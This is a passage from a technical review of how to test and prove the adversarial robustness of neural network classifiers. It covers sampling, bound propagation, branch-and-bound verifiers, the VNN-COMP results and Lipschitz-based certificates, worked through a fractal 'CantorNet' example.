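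Sutton and colleagues concluded that the boundary passes close to an image in only one or a few directions. Paiton and colleagues found more such directions, but still too few for random noise to hit often.

Random noise is poor at finding counterexamples only when typical inputs lie some distance from the boundary. In one of Sutton and colleagues' models, the two classes fill the two halves of a high-dimensional ball. If the halves touch, typical inputs lie so close to the boundary that the probability of random noise changing the label doesn't shrink to zero as the dimension grows. If a fixed gap separates the halves, this probability falls exponentially with the dimension. A moderate robust radius can therefore cause random tests to miss counterexamples.

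Sutton and colleagues extend their criticism to certification methods that add random noise. Randomized smoothing, the best known of these, doesn't need to find a counterexample, because it certifies a different classifier, which returns the label the network gives most often when noise is added to the input.

### Does high dimension force the boundary to be close?

High dimension may also make close counterexamples unavoidable. The argument relies on concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional distributions, nearly all the probability lies close to any set that contains at least half of it. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues for inputs in the unit cube. If the classifier assigns a class less than half of the cube, a random member of that class is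 either misclassified or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε, with a probability of at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the highest density of the class. If the class is spread evenly over the cube, U is 1 and the bound at ε = 1 is 99.3%, in any number of dimensions. For images, that is a short distance compared with the size of the cube. The theorem covers every measurable way of dividing the cube, so no choice of boundary, smooth or fractal, avoids it.

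The assumption about the density is much harder to satisfy. If U is above 145, as it is for any class confined to less than 1/145 of the cube, the bound at ε = 1 is negative and therefore uninformative. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reduced large photographs to a range of sizes and found that the volume each class occupies shrinks exponentially as the number of pixels grows. The theorem then no longer explains why real images are vulnerable. Yet attacks became easier with more pixels, across a variety of networks. It is still unknown whether this comes from the geometry of the data or from the design of the networks.

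### From samples to a proof

Samples can prove that the label doesn't change anywhere in a ball if there is a limit on how much the network's output can change between them. Suppose the margin of the correct class changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every input in the ball is within h of a sampled point. If the margin is above Lh at every sampled point, it is positive throughout the ball, so the label can't change. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) proves a guarantee of this kind for a grid search. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) uses a separate Lipschitz constant for each class.

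The difficulty is the number of points. Covering an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε in d dimensions, so that every input is within h of a tested point, takes about (ε/h)^d points. Even if h is half of ε, a CIFAR-10 image needs 2^3,072 points, or about 10^925. *ModelGuard* (2021), a tool for checking models while they run, avoids a uniform grid for this reason and uses a probabilistic bound on coverage instead. Because digital images can take only finitely many values, checking them all would in principle remove the need for a Lipschitz constant, but there are 3^3,072 images to check even if each of the 3,072 numbers can change by just one brightness level either way.

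Even in two dimensions, a loose Lipschitz constant can greatly increase the number of points needed to prove that a label doesn't change. In CantorNet, the label is constant within 0.1 of (1/2, 3/4), and the margin there is never below 0.15. At k = 10, the steepest slope anywhere in the square gives L of about 29,500, so proving this with a uniform grid takes about 390 million points. But L is only 1 inside the middle third, which contains the ball. The margin is 0.25 at the centre and can fall by at most 0.1 within the ball, so checking the centre alone is enough.

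Smoothness reduces the number of points needed, but that number still grows exponentially with the dimension. Troxell and colleagues consider margins whose gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. Within a small ball of radius h, a linear function approximates such a margin with an error of at most βh²/2. Because this error shrinks with the square of h, larger balls are enough. The argument doesn't hold for ReLU networks in general, because their gradient can jump.

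### The CLEVER score

Proving a good local Lipschitz constant is difficult, so one might estimate it from samples instead. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the CLEVER score, which measures the size of the gradient at random points near x. It then uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the largest gradient in the neighbourhood. Dividing the margin at x by this estimate gives an approximate lower bound on the robust radius. The score can be computed for large networks without running an attack.

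Goodfellow objected that an estimate of a bound is not a bound. His counterexample takes an ordinary, easily fooled network and first rounds each input coordinate to one of 255 levels per unit. This barely changes the network's behaviour, but it turns the output into a step function with zero slope at almost every point. The slopes CLEVER samples at random are then all zero, so it rates the network as highly robust.

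CLEVER applies only to Lipschitz continuous functions, which excludes a staircase. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with steep ramps, which makes the function Lipschitz continuous. Narrowing the ramps can make the chance that a sample lands on one arbitrarily small.

CantorNet produces the same error without any added rounding. The margin at (1/2, 3/4) is 0.25, and the size of the gradient is 1 everywhere except at the x-coordinates of the dents' walls. At k = 30, a thousand random points in the ball have a 0.26% chance of including a wall, so CLEVER would almost always estimate a radius of 0.25, well above the true value of 1/6. At k = 10, a thousand points would almost certainly include a wall, and the estimate would drop to about 0.000008, which is a true lower bound but too small to be useful.

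Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) responded in *On Extensions of CLEVER* by replacing the gradient of a non-differentiable input layer with the gradient of a smoother substitute. This solves the problem if the user knows which layer hides the gradient. In CantorNet, the flat stretches come from the ordinary ReLUs that compute the classification, so there is no separate layer to replace.

Goodfellow's report shows that a user can't tell from a CLEVER score whether it overestimates the radius. The report contains constructed examples and no measurements, so it doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary networks.

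### Estimating rare failures

If the aim is to measure the failing share of the ball, there are more efficient methods than plain sampling. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted a method called adaptive multi-level splitting:

1. Draw 10,000 random points from the ball and calculate how close each one is to failing, as the highest wrong score minus the correct score.
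2. Keep the tenth of the points that come closest, and copy them until there are 10,000 again.
3. Move each copy by a random walk that rejects any step back below the level reached.
4. Repeat until the level reaches zero, where the label changes.

Each round before the last multiplies the estimated probability by about 0.1, so a probability of 10^(−20) takes about 20 rounds instead of some 10^20 samples. The method would never stop if there were no failures, so Webb and colleagues set a threshold below which they treat the probability as zero.

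Splitting was tested on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already settled 500 claims about this network and shown 172 of them to be false. Ten billion plain samples missed the counterexamples to 8 of the false claims. Splitting found counterexamples to all 172, typically in about 3 seconds per claim instead of 3 minutes.

Splitting works well when the scores indicate how close a point is to a change of label. CantorNet's scores indicate very little about this, because outside the dents its output depends only on y. Keeping the highest-scoring points therefore moves the samples towards the top of the ball without bringing them closer to a dent. The random walk then has to hit a dent by chance, much as plain sampling does.

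Webb and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss counterexamples whose total probability is below the threshold or exactly zero. When there is an effective adversary, they recommend measuring the distance to the nearest counterexample instead.

### Probability as the goal

When perturbations arise by chance, as in the insurer's case, a low probability of failure can be the goal itself. An input's probabilistic robustness is the probability that its label stays correct under a random perturbation from a stated distribution. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) is a guide to the subject.

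Probabilistic robustness can be much easier to achieve than robustness to every perturbation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that robustness to every perturbation can require arbitrarily more training data than ordinary learning. For some classes of problems, probabilistic robustness requires no more data than ordinary learning and reduces accuracy very little, even if the permitted failure rate is tiny.

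The same network can do well on one of the two goals and badly on the other. The table shows results from *PRBench* for one architecture on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks. The last two columns give the average share of random perturbations that leave a correct label unchanged when each pixel value can shift by up to 0.03 or 0.12 on a 0-to-1 scale.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Label kept, noise up to 0.03 | Label kept, noise up to 0.12 |
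|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", while training for probabilistic robustness does little against attacks. They suggest there may be limited practical need for separate methods. But the last two columns count only images that the network classified correctly before noise was added, and adversarial training reduces their number. Multiplying these figures by accuracy gives the share of all test images classified correctly both before and after noise. At 0.03, this share is about 93% for the ordinary network and 84% for the adversarially trained one, but at 0.12 the shares are 45% and 80%, respectively. So whether the improvement is free depends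 on how much noise the application has to withstand.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, use a lower bound on probabilistic robustness as a training objective. They write the bound in terms of the divergence between two distributions, but it simplifies to Markov's inequality: the share of perturbations that fail is at most the average loss under the noise divided by the smallest loss at any failing input. At a failing input, the network gives the correct class a probability of at most 1/2, so the usual cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. An average loss of 0.01 therefore means that at most about 1.4% of perturbations fail. They report that training on this objective consistently improved probabilistic robustness. Because the bound depends on an average, a very thin region of another class hardly affects it.

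CantorNet at k = 30 would meet almost any probabilistic standard on the test case, since 99.9997% of the ball has the same label as the centre. This is the relevant figure if the perturbations are uniform and random, and a billion of them would produce about 2,600 changes of label. An attacker, however, needs only one point with a different label, such as (0.3, 0.9).

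## Which proofs by exact or bounded computation still hold?

Attacks and random samples can't rule out a counterexample between the points they test. A formal verifier uses the network's weights, biases and order of operations to derive a statement about every point in the ball. The derivation assumes nothing about the shape of the decision boundary, so the proof holds however irregular the boundary is. The verifier needs access to the weights, a rule for every operation in the network, and enough time to finish.

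### Propagating bounds

The simplest method is interval bound propagation, which replaces each input and computed value in the network with a range. The input ranges are the sides of the ℓ∞ ball. The upper limit of a weighted sum uses the upper limits of terms with positive weights and the lower limits of terms with negative weights, and the lower limit does the reverse. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to both limits gives the new range. According to *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019), this takes only two passes through the network.

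Each step keeps every value that a neuron can take somewhere in the ball, so the final range contains every score that occurs there. If the whole range lies on one side of zero, the label can't change. The range may also contain scores that never occur, which can make the method inconclusive but can't produce a false certificate.

Interval propagation proves that CantorNet's label is constant within 0.1 of (1/2, 3/4) at every depth k ≥ 2, including k = 30, where the boundary has more than 500 million dents. In this region, x runs from 0.4 to 0.6, so 1 − 3x and 3x − 2 both run from −0.8 to −0.2. Both ReLUs therefore output exactly 0, and A(x) = 0. The next copy of A turns 0 into 1, and every later copy leaves it at 1. The output is then y − 1, which is at most −0.15 throughout this region.

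For the false claim at 0.2, x runs from 0.3 to 0.7. Each of the two ReLUs can now output anything from 0 to 0.1, and adding their ranges gives 0 to 0.2. But no x makes both outputs positive, so A(x) never exceeds 0.1. The table shows how this overestimate spreads.

| Copies of A | Interval, ball of 0.1 | Interval, ball of 0.2 | True range, ball of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 0.1 |
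| 2 | 1 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.7 to 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.1 to 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 |

The output interval is from −0.45 to 0.25 at k = 2 and from −0.45 to 0.45 at k = 3. Both intervals contain zero, so the method returns "unknown".

Linear bound propagation is more precise because it records how each neuron depends on earlier ones. If a ReLU's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output is at most u(z − l)/(u − l), the straight line that joins the ends of its graph. Here l is −1.1 and u is 0.1, so the two outputs are at most (2.1 − 3x)/12 and (3x − 0.9)/12. Adding these bounds cancels the x terms and gives 0.1, which is the true maximum.

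Around (1/2, 3/4), linear bounds prove every robustness claim at distances below the robust radius, which is 1/6 + 1/(6(3^k + 2)). Interval propagation proves claims up to 1/6 + 1/(12(3^k + 1)). At k = 10, the two limits differ by only about 0.0000014.

These successes depend on how the network computes A. An equivalent formula is A(x) = max(0, 3|x − 1/2| − 1/2), and a network can compute |x − 1/2| as max(0, x − 1/2) + max(0, 1/2 − x). If x runs from 0.4 to 0.6, the interval for that sum is 0 to 0.2, twice the true maximum. The interval for A(x) becomes 0 to 0.1 instead of exactly 0. Although the boundary is the same, from k = 3 on interval propagation can no longer prove the true claim at 0.1, while linear bounds still can.

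Interval bounds can be quite weak for a general network, but Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that training that penalizes loose bounds can produce a network for which they are tight. Without such training, the certified radius can be much smaller than the true one. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) found that the best ℓ∞ radius certified by fast methods on small MNIST networks was less than half the true radius.

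Under ℓ2, part of the gap comes from the shape of the certified regions. Points at a fixed distance from the corner of a flat-sided decision boundary lie on an arc. Leino (2023) proves in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* that a method whose certified regions always have flat sides on networks with such boundaries must therefore miss some robust points.

### Splitting into cases

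A complete method must also settle the claims that bounds leave open. Fixing every ReLU as on or off makes the network linear, so linear programming can decide whether any input in the ball changes the label. Checking every combination would settle any claim, but n ReLUs have 2^n combinations.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, reduced this computation by delaying the split into cases. Their solver uses separate variables for each ReLU's input and output, and lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU function while it looks for a solution. It corrects the violations one at a time, and splits a ReLU into two cases only if repeated corrections fail. They used it on 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, for example, that the networks always report no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough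 away. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that the number of cases can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

Tjeng and colleagues hand the choice to a general-purpose optimizer. For a ReLU with input z between l and u and output v, they add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ u·a, v ≤ z − l(1 − a).

The constraints force v = z when a = 1 and v = 0 when a = 0, so they describe the network exactly. The optimizer therefore either finds an input with a different label or proves that none exists. If a can be any value between 0 and 1, the same constraints give the straight-line bound from the previous method.

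A ReLU needs such a variable only if it is unstable, meaning that the bounds leave both of its states possible within the ball. In the ball of radius 0.1, CantorNet has no unstable ReLUs at any depth. In the ball of radius 0.2 at k = 10, linear bounds leave 16 of the 50 neurons unstable.

Most leading verifiers use branch and bound. The verifier first bounds the output over the whole ball. If the result is inconclusive, it divides the problem in two, either by cutting the input range or by fixing one unstable ReLU as on in one part and off in the other. It then bounds each part and discards any where the label can't change. The parts together cover the ball, so the claim is true if every part is discarded. Fixing ReLUs eventually settles every claim, because the network is linear on each part after finitely many splits.

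On the CantorNet test case at k = 10, the search can begin by assuming that 1 − 3x is positive, which leaves x between 0.3 and 1/3. The second and third copies of A then have no unstable ReLUs. From the fourth copy on, the number entering A can lie in any third of the unit interval. If it lies in the middle third at any copy before the tenth, the final value of A is 1, and the verifier can discard that part at once. If it first lies in the middle third at the tenth copy, the input is above the floor of a dent.

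Choosing an outer third takes one split and choosing the middle third takes two, so nine well-chosen splits are enough. The verifier shows that the claim at 0.2 is false and can give a counterexample, although the gradient attack found none in the same ball.

### What a ragged boundary costs

More linear pieces inside the ball can mean more cases to check. CantorNet's curve, as constructed by Lewandowski and colleagues, has 2^(k+1) − 1 straight pieces. About a fifth of them lie within the ball of 0.2, roughly 410 at k = 10 and 430 million at k = 30. Each added copy of A would double the time for a verifier that checked every piece separately, but the search above needs only one more split.

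That search is short because the claim is false and a single dent refutes it. To prove a true claim, the verifier has to rule out counterexamples in every case, though good bounds can settle many cases at once. For example, any ball that lies below y = 1/2 needs no splitting, because A is never negative and the curve never falls below 1/2.

The number of unstable ReLUs is usually a better guide to verification time than the size of the network. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each. The first, trained to minimize a provable bound on its worst-case loss, had an average of 121 unstable ReLUs per image and took 3.5 seconds to verify. The second, trained adversarially, had 546 and took 136 seconds.

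Their exact answers also show how much an attack can miss. One MNIST network misclassified 26.1% of the test images without any perturbation. Within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.4, PGD found counterexamples for another 13.1%. The verifier raised that figure to 22.9% and proved that the remaining images had none. PGD therefore missed more than four in ten of the correctly classified images that had a counterexample.

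No known method is fast on every network. Katz and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network can meet given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause has three terms, and at least one must be true. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for true terms and 0 for false ones, a single ReLU can check a clause:

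1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

This equals 1 if any term is true and 0 otherwise. Adding the results gives the number of satisfied clauses, which equals the number of clauses only if the choice is a solution.

The network must also exclude inputs strictly between 0 and 1. To do this, Katz and colleagues compute max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a small ε and require the result to lie between 0 and ε. Every x from 0 to 1 meets that requirement, so it excludes none of them. Requiring the result to equal ε fixes the proof, since only x = 0 and x = 1 give that value.

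Local robustness is just as hard to decide. The inputs between 0 and 1 form an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/2, and one can build a score that is zero at any solution to the clauses and negative everywhere else in the ball. If the tie rule gives a score of zero the other label, the robustness claim is false exactly when the clauses have a solution.

Unless P = NP, no complete verifier can solve every problem in time polynomial in the problem's size. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't show that the running time must grow exponentially.

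### What current tools can settle

VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, gives the broadest comparison of tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 claims. Many concern local robustness, and others concern aircraft advisories, power grids and controllers. The table shows the four tools that settled the most claims and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs a PGD attack and then computes linear bounds, without branching.

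| Tool | Claims proved | Counterexamples found | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, settled 94% of the claims. SuperSimple found most of the same number of counterexamples but only about a quarter as many proofs. Part of that difference arises because SuperSimple took part in fewer benchmarks.

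Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks in the previous year's competition, as reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. α,β-CROWN also came first that year, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. Vibecheck, which came second in the later competition, is a new tool that its developers created over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

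The networks in 2026 ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN settled all 18 claims about the largest, an image classifier, though some of these claims allow only one pixel to change. It settled only 123 of 200 claims about two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters. The operations in a network and the size of the ball can therefore matter more than the number of parameters. No tool proved any of the 45 claims about traffic-sign networks that use sign functions, which jump between −1 and 1, but α,β-CROWN refuted 36.

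Another benchmark uses networks rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable ReLUs. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still settled all 120 claims, while PyRAT settled 94 and SuperSimple 52. Four tools solved all 100 problems in a benchmark built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, so NP-completeness doesn't make every such problem hard in practice.

Networks trained to be certifiable can still take a lot of computation to verify. While preparing a benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 claims about six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per claim. About 5% of the claims timed out overall, and 14% did for one network. Bosman and colleagues likewise found that complete verification took too much computation to measure robustness radii reliably for some CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks.

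A sound method can also have an unsound implementation. The competition's "incorrect results" include both refuted proofs and invalid counterexamples. A tool called Agate had 955 incorrect results, partly because of a late bug in how it handled counterexamples. On a benchmark with hidden counterexamples that attacks are unlikely to find, NeuralSAT had eight incorrect results and α,β-CROWN had one, its only one in the competition. Rounding errors can invalidate a proof that is correct in exact arithmetic.

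The competition counts unrefuted proofs as correct, so it can miss false ones. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 claims about the vision transformers, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which an attack found a counterexample, so the lack of a refutation is only weak evidence that the extra proofs are right. On other benchmarks, ACT had ten incorrect results.

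### Decision trees

Decision trees have jagged boundaries by construction. Each step in a tree compares one input coordinate with a threshold, so the inputs that end at the same leaf fill a box with sides parallel to the axes. The robust radius of an input is its distance to the nearest box with a different label. A verifier can compute this radius exactly by measuring the distance to each box, without case splitting.

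For example, a tree can approximate CantorNet by giving the label "outset" only to points directly above the floor of a dent. At k = 10 these points fill 512 boxes. The box nearest to (1/2, 3/4) is 1/6 + 3^(−10), or about 0.16668, away in ℓ∞ distance, and finding it takes 512 simple calculations. But each extra level doubles the number of boxes, so the tree has to grow as fast as the boundary becomes more ragged, while the recursive network needs only five more neurons per level.

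Practical models often add up the outputs of many trees, so a verifier must again search through combinations. It has to choose one leaf from each tree so that all the chosen boxes share a point inside the ball. With 100 trees of eight leaves each, there are 8^100 combinations, although in most of them the boxes share no point. Such models can encode 3-SAT more directly than ReLU networks, using one small tree for each clause and a threshold of 1/2 to turn each input into true or false. Deciding their robustness is therefore also NP-hard.

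Bounds and branching also work for tree ensembles. Adding the highest value each tree can reach within the ball gives an upper bound on the ensemble's total. If the bound is too loose, the verifier can split the ball at one of the trees' thresholds and bound each part separately.

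## When does a limit on how fast scores change give a guarantee?

A formal verifier has to analyse the network again for every ball. A Lipschitz constant, the most a function's output can change per unit change of its input, applies to the whole network, so it only has to be computed once for all inputs. After that, as Brau and colleagues point out, each certificate requires a single evaluation of the network.

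### From a margin to a radius

With two classes, one score g is enough: the label is A where g is zero or more, and B where it is negative. Suppose g has Lipschitz constant L, so that |g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all inputs. If x and x′ have different labels, zero lies between g(x) and g(x′) or equals one of them, so the two values differ by at least |g(x)|. The distance between the inputs is then at least |g(x)|/L. This is true of every x′ with a different label, so

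r(x) ≥ |g(x)| / L.

In the linear example, the margin at (2, 1) and the Euclidean Lipschitz constant are both 5, so the certificate is 1, the exact radius.

With more classes, let L limit the change in the whole list of scores F, measured in the same norm ℓp as the input. If the label changes from y to j, the difference F_y − F_j must fall by at least the margin M(x), the gap between the two highest scores at x. By Hölder's inequality, the difference between two entries of a list can change by at most 2^(1/q) times the length of the change in the list, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Therefore

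r(x) ≥ M(x) / (2^(1/q) · L).

The factor 2^(1/q) is √2 for ℓ2 and 2 for ℓ∞. It allows for one score falling while the other rises, which may not happen. In the linear example, class B's score is always 5, so the general formula gives 0.71 at (2, 1) instead of 1. Bounding the difference between the two scores directly avoids this underestimate.

Brau and colleagues state the result for every perturbation up to and including the certified length. At exactly that length, however, the scores can tie and the tie-breaking rule may change the label, so the guarantee covers only shorter perturbations.

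### Any boundary can have a gentle score

The proof uses no derivatives and assumes nothing about the boundary. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) note in *Pay attention to your loss* that the constraint limits the slope of the score, not the shape of the boundary. Dividing a network's scores by L gives a network with constant 1 and the same labels. The certificates stay the same because the margin and the constant shrink by the same factor. Béthune and colleagues also trained a network with constant 1 to 99.96% accuracy on randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10.

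For two classes, the best possible score is the signed distance s(x), which equals r(x) where the label is A and −r(x) where it is B. Its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. If x and y have the same label, this follows from the earlier result that r changes by no more than the distance moved. If their labels differ, the straight line between them crosses the boundary at some point b, so

r(x) + r(y) ≤ ‖x − b‖ + ‖b − y‖ = ‖x − y‖.

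When the score s(x) is the signed distance to the decision boundary, it changes at a rate of at most 1, and the certificate |s(x)|/1 equals the robust radius. Béthune and colleagues prove this for classes with a gap between them. If the classes meet, the signed distance is zero on the boundary, so the labels there have to come from the tie rule.

For the middle-thirds Cantor boundary, the signed distance is a row of triangles, one over each gap, pointing up for label A and down for label B. Each triangle is half as high as its gap is wide, so the certificate at 1/2 is 1/6. There are infinitely many triangles, but no slope is steeper than 1. For the fat Cantor boundary, the signed distance is zero on half of the interval, where the true radius is also zero.

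For the classifier based on rational numbers, the score is zero everywhere and correctly certifies nothing. No other continuous score could certify anything either, because none can separate two dense classes.

Béthune and colleagues also trained a network with constant 1 to approximate the signed distance to the fourth stage of a Koch snowflake, a closed curve made of Koch curves, which shows that such networks can approximately fit very jagged boundaries. *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (2024) states that a network with constant 1 cannot overestimate the true distance, even during training. Strictly, this is true of the distance to the network's own boundary, which may be slightly away from the intended one, but a robustness certificate depends only on the network's own boundary.

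### Two scores for CantorNet

The recursive CantorNet uses a much steeper score, y − A^(k)(x)/2 − 1/2. On the walls of the dents, the score changes by 3^k/2 per unit of x and by 1 per unit of y, so its Lipschitz constant under ℓ∞ is 3^k/2 + 1. At (1/2, 3/4) the score is −0.25, which gives a certified radius of 0.25/(3^k/2 + 1).

The true constant of a large network is usually too hard to compute, so the table also shows the certificate computed from the standard substitute, the product of the layers' constants. With Lewandowski and colleagues' weights, each copy of A multiplies this product by 6, and the output layer multiplies it by 1.5.

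| k | True constant | Certificate from true constant | Certificate from product | True ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.5 | 0.045 | 0.0046 | 0.1818 |
| 5 | 122.5 | 0.0020 | 0.000021 | 0.1673 |
| 10 | 29,525.5 | 0.0000085 | 0.0000000028 | 0.1667 |

At k = 10, even the certificate from the true constant is about 20,000 times smaller than the radius. That certificate is valid but too small to prove the true claim at distance 0.1, which interval bounds prove easily.

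One remedy is to use a constant that holds only near the input. The constant of 1 in the middle third, for example, certifies any distance below 1/6. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes a method by Jordan and Dimakis that uses mixed-integer programming to find the exact constant of a ReLU network over a chosen region. The method handles the corners of the ReLUs by allowing every slope between 0 and 1 there, but it takes much more computation than multiplying layer constants.

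The other remedy is to change the score and keep the boundary. Let D(x) be the horizontal distance from x to the floor of the nearest dent, and consider

h(x, y) = 2 · 3^(−k) · (y − 1/2) − D(x).

Each dent widens on both sides by 2 · 3^(−k) per unit of height, so h is positive exactly on the outset. D is a distance, so it changes by at most 1 per unit of x, and the constant of h under ℓ∞ is only 1 + 2 · 3^(−k). At (1/2, 3/4), D is 1/6 + 3^(−k) and h is −(1/6 + 3^(−k)/2). Dividing by the constant gives

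1/6 + 1/(6(3^k + 2)),

which is the exact robust radius at every depth from 2 up.

A ReLU network can also compute h with a number of neurons proportional to k. It folds the unit interval at the middle, stretches the outer third to full width, and repeats these steps. The two networks are therefore similar in size and label every input the same way, but at k = 10 their certificates differ by a factor of 20,000.

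### Corners under the Euclidean norm

Leino generalizes this result, proving that for any boundary a Lipschitz score can produce, some Lipschitz score with the same labels certifies every robust input. Lipschitz certification is therefore complete in the sense that a designer who may choose the scores can certify every robust input, but the scores a network already has may not certify them all.

Under ℓ2, a ReLU network can't always compute a score that certifies the full distance to the boundary, because its level lines are made of straight segments, while the points at a fixed distance from a corner lie on an arc. Suppose the label is A wherever max(x₁, x₂) is positive. This maximum is itself a score with Lipschitz constant 1. At (1, 1) it certifies a radius of 1, but the nearest boundary point is the corner at (0, 0), which is 1.41 away. With n coordinates, the score at (1, …, 1) still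 certifies a radius of 1, while the true radius is √n, or about 55 for an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

Leino also compares volumes. This score certifies no input as robust at radius ε in the cube of side ε just outside the corner. In ten dimensions, only 0.25% of that cube is within ε of the boundary, so nearly all the inputs in it are robust at that radius but go uncertified.

Adding neurons can round off the score's level lines. Two hidden neurons were enough to represent the corner in the plane, but certifying nearly all the points in a synthetic dataset arranged around it took a network with 200. This difficulty doesn't arise under ℓ∞, because the ℓ∞ distance to a piecewise linear boundary is itself piecewise linear. CantorNet's score h relies on this property.

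### Building networks with a known constant

For an ordinarily trained network, the product of the layers' constants is usually far too large to be useful. Designers therefore build networks in which every layer has a constant of at most 1, so the product is also at most 1. The ℓ2 constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix stretches any vector. Orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, are the usual choice because they keep this constant at 1 without shrinking differences between inputs.

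Brau and colleagues describe several ways to get orthogonal weight matrices. Adding a penalty to the training loss pushes the weights towards orthogonality, but doesn't guarantee that they reach it. A stricter method computes the weights from unrestricted parameters with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, such as the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, where θ is any square matrix. An optimizer can also start with orthogonal weights and keep them orthogonal at every training step.

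The other parts of the network also affect the guarantee. ReLUs have constant 1, but they erase differences between negative values, which makes the scores flatter than necessary. Many designs instead sort values in pairs, which preserves the vector's length. Standard attention layers, the main component of transformers, have no finite constant over all inputs because they multiply parts of the input together. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

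A known constant doesn't help much if the margins are tiny, so training also has to enlarge them. To certify a Euclidean distance ε, a network with constant 1 needs a margin of at least √2 · ε, and some training losses penalize any shortfall. A large margin alone isn't enough. In one example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image but lost all of it within a distance of about 0.07. A network with constant 1 certified a radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

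Larger margins usually reduce accuracy. Béthune and colleagues control this trade-off by multiplying the scores by a constant, the temperature, inside the training loss. Raising the temperature tends to give higher accuracy but smaller certificates. At the other extreme, Béthune and colleagues prove that a classifier that maximizes the average certificate, counted as negative for misclassified inputs, can misclassify nearly half of all inputs, even when the true classes don't overlap.

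### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network labels correctly and whose label is guaranteed not to change within a given distance. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with up to two billion parameters by keeping the weights orthogonal at every step, and replaced convolutions with simple shifts of the image. They prove that a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, possibly reversing its sign, and does nothing else.

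The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, a leading design from 2025, on CIFAR-10. Distances are in ℓ2, and "extra images" means that training also used images from a generative model.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
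| BRONet, extra images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, extra images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The best network in the table provably classifies more than two thirds of test images correctly under any perturbation of size up to 0.28. By contrast, Paiton and colleagues found that perturbations of at most 0.25 changed an ordinary network's label for nearly all the images they tested.

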